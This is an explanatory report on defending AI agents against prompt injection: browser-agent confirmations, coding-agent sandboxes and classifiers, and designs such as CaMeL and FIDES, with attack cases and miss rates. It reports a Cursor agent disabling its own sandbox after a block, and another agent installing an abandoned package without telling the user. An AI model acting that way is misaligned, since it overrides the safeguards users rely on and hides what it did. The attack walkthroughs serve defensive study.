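Google's December 2025 design for Chrome required the user's confirmation at several points in a task. One was before Gemini visited certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Chrome checked each site against a fixed list, so an injection could not make it skip this confirmation. Chrome also asked before signing in to a site through Google Password Manager. The model never has direct access to stored passwords, so an injection can't make it reveal them, but a misled agent could still misuse an account once the user has let it sign in.

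For other actions, Chrome combined fixed rules with models that recognise consequential steps. Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a payment or a message, a weaker commitment than the one for listed sites. Google's *The new era of browsing* says Gemini will stop and ask for confirmation or hand over to the user on tasks such as purchases and social media posts.

According to the current help page, Gemini shows the user a plan and waits for approval before it starts. It aims to ask again before it sends communications, changes the user's data, submits a web form, schedules an event or visits a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. It may ask the user to take over to complete a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account.

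When an agent asks the user to approve its initial plan, the user can correct a misunderstanding, but the agent may not yet have read the page that contains the injection. A request just before the agent sends a message is more useful, because the user can check the recipient and the text. Asking the user to take over a payment goes further, because the payment then needs the user's own action.

Google describes monitoring as the most important way for users to protect themselves during auto browse, and holds them responsible for what Gemini does, including mistaken purchases. Chrome shows a log of the agent's steps and lets the user pause or stop the task. But it seems too optimistic to treat constant attention as the main protection, because people use an agent partly so that they don't have to watch the work. An injection may also be invisible on the page, and users may have more trouble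 spotting a detail that shouldn't be there in a plausible form than noticing that Gemini has opened the wrong account.

### Site permissions in Claude's browser product

When Anthropic began piloting its Chrome extension in August 2025, it let users grant or revoke Claude's access to individual websites in the settings. It also blocked some categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Claude asked users before taking high-risk actions such as publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Some of these safeguards remained even when users chose a more autonomous mode.

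The main difference from Chrome's design is that the user chooses the sites, rather than a model, so an injection can't add a site by making it sound useful. But the user's permission may be broader than the task. Someone who lets Claude use their webmail on Monday to find a receipt may leave that access in place on Tuesday, when Claude is reading a hostile page for an unrelated task. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets aim to allow only what the current task needs, but they rely on a model to work that out.

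Neither approach governs what the agent does within a permitted site. Anthropic's later action classifier and Google's critic address this by examining the agent's proposed actions. User confirmation then adds another check, since the user may know that they have no business with the recipient.

### Code, second models and attentive users

Most of these controls combine a rule in ordinary software with somebody's judgement. The table lists the fixed limits on what a misled main model can do and what can still go wrong.

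| Control | What ordinary software enforces | What still depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Url | ChatGPT automatically fetches only addresses it can treat as safe | The user's answer to a warning |
| Lockdown Mode | ChatGPT has no live browsing, and several features are off | Administrators' choice of apps, and users' decisions to switch the mode off |
| User Alignment Critic | Chrome does not carry out an action that the critic vetoes | The critic's view of whether an action serves the user's goal |
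| Agent Origin Sets | Gemini can act only on origins in the permitted set | The gating function's view of which origins are relevant |
| Chrome's sensitive-site check | Chrome asks before Gemini visits a listed site | The user's answer |
| Chrome's confirmation of messages and purchases | Fixed rules cover some cases | A model's recognition of other cases, and the user's answer |
| Claude's site permissions | Claude needs access to a site before it can work there | The user's choice of sites |

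The difference can be expressed as a probability. Suppose that an injection misleads the main model with probability p. Let q be the probability that a second model then approves the harmful action, and r the probability that the user approves it after that. The chance of harm is:

p × q × r

With invented values of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, the result is 0.001, or one attack in 1,000. This is one-twentieth of the chance with the main model alone. But q and r must describe attacks that have already passed the earlier checks. If the same believable story works on the main model, the critic and the user, both values could be close to 1, and the extra checks would add little. A deterministic control that removes the harmful action reduces the chance to zero, however persuasive the story is, provided that the software works as intended and the attacker has no other route.

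Written rules for the main model don't give this kind of protection. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested an agent that held a secret and read hostile content. A confidentiality rule that forbade disclosure "in any form" reduced the leak rate from 31.9 per cent to zero. When the rule instead named particular behaviours and left out the general prohibition, the leak rate was 48.8 per cent. A developer would have had no way to know in advance that this reasonable-looking alternative would do so badly.

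The researchers also attacked the ChatGPT product, and no secret leaked in 48 valid trials. When they reached the model through OpenAI's programming interface, it leaked in up to 100 per cent of cases. Controls around the model could explain the difference, but so could different instructions or other features of the product. The researchers couldn't observe ChatGPT's internal workings and did not attribute the result to any cause. If the trials were independent, zero leaks in 48 is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

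The right control for the email assistant depends on what the user wants it to do. If it only has to summarise messages, the developer can remove its ability to send mail and stop it from loading unverified web addresses. If it also has to arrange deliveries, it must be able to send the user's home address to some people. The developer could allow mail only to a courier that the user has approved, which would still be a deterministic control. If the user wants the assistant to write to anyone who has a good reason to ask, a fixed list of recipients is not enough, and a second model or the user has to judge the reason.

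## How are coding agents kept from running an attacker's commands?

Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI read a project's files, change them and run commands in a shell, the text interface to a computer's operating system. One shell command can delete a folder, install a program or upload a file, so an agent that follows an injection can do nearly anything its user could. A fixed list of approved recipients can work for an email assistant, but nobody can list in advance every command a programming task will need.

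Strangers write much of what coding agents read. A typical project depends on packages of ready-made code from public registries, and if the project is public, outsiders can also file issues, usually bug reports or requests. The developer's machine holds credentials, such as server login keys and tokens for publishing code. A coding agent with internet access therefore often starts with all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

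Many companies also run these agents unattended, on servers that respond to new issues and code changes. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reported on researchers who examined agents in the three vendors' own GitHub repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. An injection in a GitHub issue led Claude Code to run the researchers' code, which could steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. Anthropic issued several patches. Google rated the Gemini CLI flaw 10.0, the maximum severity score, and changed how the agent decides what to trust when it runs without a user. The weakness in Codex involved a writable AGENTS file, which models should normally follow under the Model Spec. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that the security engineer Aonan Guan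 hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through injections in comments.

### Sandboxes and secrets

A sandbox limits which files a command can read or change and which network addresses it can contact. These limits are deterministic and apply to the programs that the agent starts.

A developer can limit the sandbox's network access with a domain allow-list, which permits connections only to named sites such as a package registry. If malicious code tries to send a stolen key to the attacker's server, the connection fails. The list gives less protection if a permitted site accepts uploads from anyone, as code-hosting sites do, because the attacker can collect the data there. A developer can also keep credentials out of the sandbox altogether, so that malicious code running there can't steal them. The tests for a date-formatting function, for example, don't need the key to the company's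 servers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. The developer has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

The agent must also be unable to switch the sandbox off, because a sandbox that the model can disable is only as reliable as the model or the person who has to approve the change. In a test of Cursor, another coding agent, a web page supplied a harmful command, and the user approved it with one keypress. The sandbox blocked the command. The agent then turned off the sandbox and tried again, although the page hadn't told it to (Help Net Security, *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, 2026). The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October.

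### What the user agrees to

Coding agents ask for approval at two main points. When the user opens a project, the agent may ask whether to trust the folder. Later, it may ask before it runs a command or changes a file.

When a coding agent asks whether to trust a folder, agreeing can allow more than many users would expect. A project can include a configuration file that names helper programs, such as a database connector, for the agent to start. These helpers connect through MCP, a standard for giving AI models access to outside tools. Once the user trusts the folder, a helper can run with all the user's permissions before the model has done anything. The security company Adversa AI compared the trust prompts in four products, and Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reported that all four preselected the answer that trusts the folder.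 Gemini CLI listed the helpers by name, while Copilot CLI didn't mention them. Claude Code once let users trust a folder with its helpers disabled, but Anthropic removed that option. When Claude Code runs on a server through Anthropic's GitHub Action, the prompt never appears.

Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research on built-in browsers, says the trust prompt "provides zero protection to the user" because an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone accepts. That is too strong for a prompt like Gemini CLI's, which gives a careful reader something to check, but it is reasonable for a prompt without specifics.

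Reading approval prompts carefully helps only if they are accurate. In July 2026 the security company Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a flaw in six coding assistants, including Claude Code and Google's Antigravity. In several of them, the prompt showed a harmless file while the agent wrote to a sensitive one. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reported that Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw, while Anthropic called the scenario "outside our threat model".

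Users can set command rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. These rules can be narrow, such as one that allows a code formatter, but a rule that allows any command starting with "python" permits almost anything, because Python can run whatever program the agent writes.

The products' checks differ in what they cover and in how a user can loosen them.

| Product | Check | What loosens it |
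|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | By default, a classifier reviews risky actions (auto mode) | Bypass-permissions mode removes the review |
| Claude Code on Enterprise plans and through the API, August 2026 | By default, the user approves commands and edits | Command rules, auto mode or bypass-permissions mode |
| Codex | In Auto-review mode, commands judged safe run without the user's approval | Full Access mode |
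| Gemini CLI | A folder-trust prompt lists the project's helpers, with trust as the default answer | Accepting the prompt lets the helpers start |
| Copilot CLI | A folder-trust prompt doesn't mention helpers, with trust as the default answer | Accepting the prompt lets the helpers start |

### Why Anthropic stopped asking about every command

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running most commands. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97 per cent. The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to disagree when a decision seems worth their attention.

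Many users had also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic counted 5 per cent that allowed any command and another 43 per cent that allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. For these users, a new check could be an improvement even if it was no better than careful human review.

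Anthropic compared the two kinds of review in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands (143), while the auto mode classifier blocked 89 per cent (937). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers rejected. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

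The testers had none of their own code or credentials at stake, so developers working on real projects might do better than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to do much better to close the gap. The fall over a session is more useful to designers, because it suggests that adding prompts makes each one less effective.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans.

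### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude can read and search files without the classifier's review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and undo those changes. Narrow rules that let specific commands skip review still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as the rule for Python, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands. The classifier judges all other actions, including the remaining shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

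The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a misled agent's explanations could lead the classifier to approve a bad command. It also removes the contents of files, web pages and other tool results, much as Google keeps page content from the critic in Chrome. If instructions injected into a file lead the agent to try to upload the project's passwords, the classifier can block the upload because the user didn't ask for it.

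The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block, including data theft, searches for credentials, and running code copied from outside repositories. It is meant to treat anything the user hasn't authorised as forbidden, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion. By default it trusts only the repository the agent is working in, and a company can add its own domains and storage. These additions guide a model's judgement, so they are weaker than a sandbox's domain allow-list, which blocks connections to unlisted domains.

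Each review has up to two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the classifier reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic published error rates for both stages.

| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
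| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Action allowed | 6.6 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft | Action allowed | 1.8 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because constant false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was supposed to end. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over, or the process stops if nobody is present.

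The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. These misses involved an overeager agent and no attacker, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness by asking for something close to what the user had requested.

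Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public or private. It did this partly in response to work by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

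### What the classifier adds against injections

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 indirect injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The classifier added little to the models' own resistance, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded on average when the latest Claude models ran with permission checks bypassed.

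Automatic review made a bigger difference in Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent of attempts succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83 per cent in Auto-review mode. Both companies' agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test did not include the companies' own browser safeguards. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

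Other researchers have misled both classifiers. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute hid instructions in an open-source project and asked Claude Code and Codex to review it. Both agents ran the researchers' code without asking the user, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The attack worked with several models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The demonstration doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that a perfect score on 720 attempts doesn't guarantee protection against a differently designed attack.

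Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode removes the risk. At launch, the company still recommended using the feature in isolated environments (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The classifier approves commands in place of the user, but it doesn't limit what an approved command can do, as a sandbox would.

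### Installing a package and running the tests

Suppose a developer downloads a public project, opens it in Claude Code in auto mode, and asks the agent to add a charting package and run the tests. A different control applies to each step.

| Step | What can stop an attack | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Open the project | The developer can decline to trust the folder | If the developer accepts, the project's helper programs can run with the developer's permissions |
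| Read the instructions and code | A probe scans the text and adds a warning if it detects an injection | The probe may miss the injection, or Claude may follow it despite the warning |
| Install the package | The classifier can block a package that the user didn't ask for | The requested package may itself be malicious or unsafe |
| Run the tests | The classifier can block the command, and a sandbox can limit the files and network addresses the tests reach | Without a sandbox, the tests can read credentials and send them out |
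| Read the test results | The probe scans the output | An injection may look like ordinary advice on fixing an error |
| Upload the finished code | The classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted | The classifier may misjudge the upload, or the data may have left during the tests |

The classifier allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists as requirements. This spares the user many interruptions, but a stranger may have written the list. If the agent has to choose a package itself, it may choose badly even without an attacker. Glow Labs examined sessions in which coding agents had installed or suggested outdated MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to outside tools. In 98 per cent of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its training data. One agent looked up a package, received a notice that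 its maintainers had abandoned it, and installed it without telling the user (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, 2026). The study covered only sessions with outdated servers, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. One of the servers had a flaw that would let an injection run any command, even if the developer had approved only web browsing.

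Running the tests is the hardest step for a classifier to judge, because the command is short and routine but the programs it starts may be dangerous. Anthropic's classifier can examine a script that Claude wrote, because the script appears among Claude's actions. It doesn't normally receive the contents of a script that came with the project, because those arrive as tool results, which are withheld to protect the classifier from injections. A human who approves the command without opening the test files also can't tell what it will run.

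A sandbox can limit the harm from a malicious test without detecting that the test is malicious. If the sandbox blocks the network and holds no credentials, the test can damage the project or waste computing time, but it can't steal the developer's keys. This makes a sandbox the best control for running tests. However, developers may be most tempted to loosen it at this step, since some tests need a database or an outside service.

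The results can then carry an injection too. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied attackers who control a service the project communicates with while it runs, such as a test system or another team's server, and put instructions in the service's error messages. Ten kinds of attack, including exposing information and wasting resources, succeeded in 61.3 per cent of trials on Codex and 58.7 per cent on Claude Code. Both products resisted many of the openly suspicious requests but often followed those that resembled routine maintenance.

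To find out why error messages work so well, Fu and colleagues gave agents the same malicious text in three places. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded in 2.2 per cent of trials when the text was in a file, 57.8 per cent when it was in a log, and 97.8 per cent when it came back as an error after the agent's own action. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rates were 8.9, 35.6 and 93.3 per cent. When an agent is fixing a fault, error messages are a normal source of instructions, much as a letting agent's email is for an assistant told to follow it.

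These success rates are compatible with Trajectory Labs' result of zero for Claude Code, because Trajectory Labs counted irreversible harms such as fraud and the theft of sensitive data, while some of Fu and colleagues' attacks had milder aims, such as trapping an agent in a costly loop of repeated tests. Among written warnings, general ones did little, and explicit restrictions stopped many attacks but also made the agents refuse legitimate work.

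### The flaw that all four products shared

Coding agents also install plugins, which add abilities and run with the user's permissions. To prevent an author from replacing a harmless plugin with a malicious one, a marketplace can pin it. This means a reviewer approves one exact version of the code, and the agent should install only that version.

On 17 September 2026, three researchers at the security company AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not properly enforce the pin. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents never verified that they had received the approved code. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the agent would still report the approved version. The attacker would gain the same access to files and company systems as the person running the agent. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the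 background by default, so the replacement could reach existing users without any action on their part.

This attack isn't prompt injection, because the model doesn't have to follow any instruction. Training the model to resist injections therefore gives no protection, and neither does a classifier that reviews the model's actions. AIR had working demonstrations against all four products. Its headline figure of "millions of agents affected" refers to agents exposed, not known victims. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and filter that it says were unaffected.

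AIR had found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Their responses differed:

- Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of the fix in the release notes.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly. AIR verified the fix on 12 August.
- Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not fixed Copilot when Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported on the flaw on 21 September. GitHub replied that its own hosting service blocks a step that the attack needs. The researchers objected that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*.
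- Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. It advises users to move to Antigravity, which doesn't have the same pinning system, as Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reported.

None of the four had published a security advisory by 18 September, so a company that waits for advisories before updating could have stayed vulnerable even after a fix was available. GitHub's reply has some merit, since AIR agrees that a marketplace could block the attack on Copilot by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub. That restriction wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, where the flaw works differently, so its remaining users would have to remove their plugins or switch products.

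## Why are designs with stronger guarantees rarely shipped?

In ChatGPT, Gemini in Chrome and Claude Code, the model that reads untrusted text also chooses the next action, and the surrounding controls are meant to catch or contain bad choices. Researchers have proposed designs that separate reading untrusted text from choosing actions. In these designs, the text can supply values, such as a date or the wording of a summary, but cannot determine which actions the agent takes.

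This design is the closest anyone has come to the parameterised query that Willison hoped for in 2022. A plan based on the user's request corresponds to the fixed SQL query. Ordinary software separates the plan from the untrusted text, so no model has to learn to distinguish them.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the basic version of these designs. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and carries data between the two models. It stores untrusted text under a name such as $VAR1, and the privileged model sees only the name.

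If the user asks for a summary of the day's email, the process is:

1. The privileged model asks for the day's messages. The controller fetches them and stores them as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the messages to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The stranger's request for the home address reaches only the quarantined model, and only the privileged model can send mail. Willison assumed that the quarantined model might obey an attacker at any moment, so the protection doesn't depend on that model's training or on a filter.

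The user still reads whatever the quarantined model wrote. An injection could make the summary leave out a message, or tell the user to paste private data into a website. The controller also has to stop the summary from loading images, because loading them could leak data, as in EchoLeak. Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's answer only when the controller can check it against a fixed list, such as a set of categories.

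Simon Willison called his own dual-LLM design "pretty bad". It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

### How CaMeL traces a value to its source

Google DeepMind found a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern and built the CaMeL system to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes DeepMind's example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can plant text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows the steps the user asked for but sends the document to the attacker.

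The email assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the user asks it to send their home address to a courier, whose email address is in today's messages, and the stranger has written to say that the courier's address has changed. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a program before any model reads the messages. The program would look roughly like this:

```
messages = get_todays_email()
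courier = ask_quarantined_model("Find the courier's email address",
                                messages, output=EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=courier, body=home_address)
```

The program is written in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL runs it with its own interpreter. The interpreter gives every value tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. The quarantined model took the courier's address from messages sent by outsiders, so the address counts as untrusted too.

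Before each tool call, CaMeL's interpreter checks a policy. A mail policy might let CaMeL send messages to addresses the user already trusts and ask the user about any others. CaMeL tracks where each address came from, so it can treat one from an untrusted message as untrusted without having to detect the stranger's lie.

| What the stranger's email attempts | Dual LLM | CaMeL with this policy |
|---|---|---|
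| To have the assistant send the home address while summarising | Prevented, because the plan has no sending step | Prevented, because the program has no sending step |
| To replace the courier's email address with the stranger's | Possible | Stopped, unless the user approves the address |
| To replace it with another trusted contact's address | Possible | Possible |
| To put a false delivery day in the summary | Possible | Possible |

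A stricter policy could stop the mail to the wrong contact by also checking whether that contact may read the home address. But no policy on tool calls can establish whether the delivery day is true, because the design controls what the agent does with a value and cannot distinguish a false value from a true one in the right field.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Willison values CaMeL because it relies on established security engineering instead of another layer of AI. It could also improve privacy, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. The quarantined model could therefore be small enough to run on the user's own device, and the company providing the larger model would never see the email.

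### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL plans in advance, which is awkward when the next step depends on what a message says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time and labels data as it arrives.

Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. If the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is trusted only if both are. Its permitted readers, R, are those allowed to read both:

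R(xy) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Suppose the user and the courier may read the delivery notice, while the user and the stranger may read the stranger's message. Once the planning model has read both, only the user may read anything it writes, because only the user is allowed to read both sources. FIDES can therefore stop a reply to the stranger without checking whether it contains the home address.

Ordinary software checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text has influenced it. Another allows the agent to send information only to recipients permitted to read it.

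If the planning model read one untrusted email, the integrity policy would block many later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables, as the Dual LLM pattern does, and showing the planning model only trusted results. A second, quarantined model can process the text in those variables.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from that text. For instance, a user may ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, which conveys at most one bit, and a policy can treat that as too little to carry an instruction. The quarantined model then puts the meeting's details into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it.

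An attacker could still cause a false yes and add a bogus meeting to the calendar. Costa and colleagues also note that a malicious email could make a summary come out empty. FIDES also doesn't stop someone who can observe the agent's tool calls from inferring a little private information from their order.

### Letting through only numbers and fixed choices

Yes-or-no answers are a minor feature of FIDES, but *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole design on them. Its quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list written by the developer. It may not return free text, so an injected command cannot reach the privileged model.

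The researchers built three agents in this way. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each product review and scores its support for the product and its relevance, each from 0 to 10. The privileged model sees the median scores and the number of reviews. A malicious reviewer can still submit a false opinion, but the median limits the effect of one review among many. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of standard time slots.

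The third agent fixes software bugs. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a bug category, file numbers and line numbers. Another model then writes three repair plans without seeing the report. A quarantined judge reads the report and chooses a plan, but can return only the plan's number.

Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to decide what the bug-fixing agent's quarantined model should return. Their design also doesn't prevent deception, since an attacker could get the model to point to the wrong file.

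### Prismata and the web

FIDES and CaMeL can attach a policy to a tool such as "send email" because its purpose is known. A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and the same click command might buy a product, answer a review or reset a password. The agent has to read the page to know what a button does, and the page may contain an attacker's text.

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a design from UC Berkeley that filters each web page before it reaches the agent. A web page is a tree of nested elements. For every button or form field, Prismata gives a model the user's task and only the chain of elements leading from the top of the tree to that control. The model then decides whether the task needs the control. A malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision because it isn't in the model's input.

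The researchers examined over 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on more than 1,500 popular websites. Only 1.2 per cent of the content lay on a chain leading to a control. In those cases, Prismata reads the chain from the outside in and looks for a sign of untrusted content, such as the heading "Customer Reviews", before it reaches the reviews. It can then hide everything in that section from the agent or make it read-only. An attacker's text could still influence the labels in about 0.1 per cent of the sampled cases.

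Prismata uses ordinary software to remove the hidden content from the agent's view and reject any click on a control that the task doesn't need. If the user asks for a summary of their webmail, Prismata should disable the send button, whereas Chrome's Agent Origin Sets allow or block the mail site as a whole. If the user asks the agent to reply to messages, the button has to stay. Prismata doesn't stop attacks that use only the permissions the task requires, and it doesn't yet cover agents that work from screenshots.

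### What the protection costs in completed tasks

The researchers ran their agents with and without each design. The completion figures are for tasks without an attack.

| Design | Test and model | Tasks completed: without → with | Successful attacks: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with policy checks | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84.3 → 50.0 per cent | 152 → 0 injections |
| Type-directed shopping agent | WebShop, GPT-4o | 21.8 → 22.4 per cent | 31.7 → 0 per cent of purchases diverted |
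| Type-directed calendar agent | Simulated email exchanges, GPT-4o | 90.0 → 91.0 per cent | 63.0 → 0 per cent of exchanges leaked calendar data |
| Type-directed bug-fixing agent | 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | 68.3 → 45.0 per cent | 98.9 → 0 per cent of runs created the attacker's file |
| Prismata | WebArena | 29.9 → 26.6 per cent | 85.5 → 0.7 per cent average success rate |

The completion rates for FIDES are simple averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy checks, which completes 41.9 per cent on average. A company that replaced an unprotected agent with FIDES would see task completion fall by about 34 percentage points.

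Blocked actions don't cause most of that fall. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES still completes 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic agent, partly because GPT-4o confuses variable names and makes unnecessary tool calls. A better model recovers some of the loss. FIDES completed 41 per cent of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 per cent with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Both models are now old, so the table probably overstates how many tasks FIDES would lose with a current one.

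A better model can't recover information that the design withholds. The bug-fixing agent used a much stronger model but still succeeded about a third less often, because the model making the repair never read the description of the problem. The shopping and calendar agents succeeded as often as before, since they needed only a few numbers or time slots.

The results showing zero successful attacks also depend on certain conditions. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer has to choose the labels without knowing where attacks will come from, and a wrong label removes the guarantee for that data. The type-directed design's zero follows from how the system is built, provided that no free text reaches the privileged model.

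Without an attack, Prismata's filter reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by only about one-ninth. But that agent already failed seven in ten tasks without the filter, and a more capable agent might attempt tasks that the filter interferes with more often. Under attack, the filter also helped the user, raising the share of tasks completed from 4.5 to 23.0 per cent.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

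A developer can also reduce the risk without labels or a second model. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside.

Meta's example, an Email-Bot, has all three properties because it reads new messages from anyone, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. The developer could remove its ability to send mail, or let it read only messages from trusted senders. If the product needs all three properties, a person should supervise the bot, for instance by approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

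Meta's Rule of Two extends Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns data theft, to actions such as deleting files. It is easy to apply but much coarser than CaMeL, which lets an agent keep all three properties and controls how data moves between them. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram in which Meta marks every pair of properties as "Safe". That label is too generous, because hidden text in a CV can mislead a screening system that has no other access, though the rule's stated aim is only to avoid the highest-impact consequences of prompt injection.

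### Has any mainstream product adopted these designs?

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, said that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. It named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The article was on Sophos' blog by 12 May 2026, and SC World published the same text as a sponsored article in August.

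On 20 May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Once a developer turns FIDES on, it hides untrusted tool results from the main model by default and has a quarantined model process them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes FIDES as an implementation of the Dual LLM pattern, so Microsoft had released one before SC World published the claim. But Microsoft calls the feature experimental and released it in a toolkit for developers, not in a finished assistant.

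GitHub Copilot CLI is a closer test because programmers use it directly. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for FIDES that users can switch on. Suppose an outsider opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. If the agent reads both the issue and the private repository, Copilot CLI labels the agent's context untrusted and private, and a policy stops the agent from posting to a public channel. The checks cover only selected tools from GitHub's own server. Microsoft mentions a quarantined model for Agent Framework but not for Copilot CLI, so Copilot CLI seems to use the labels without the Dual LLM part.

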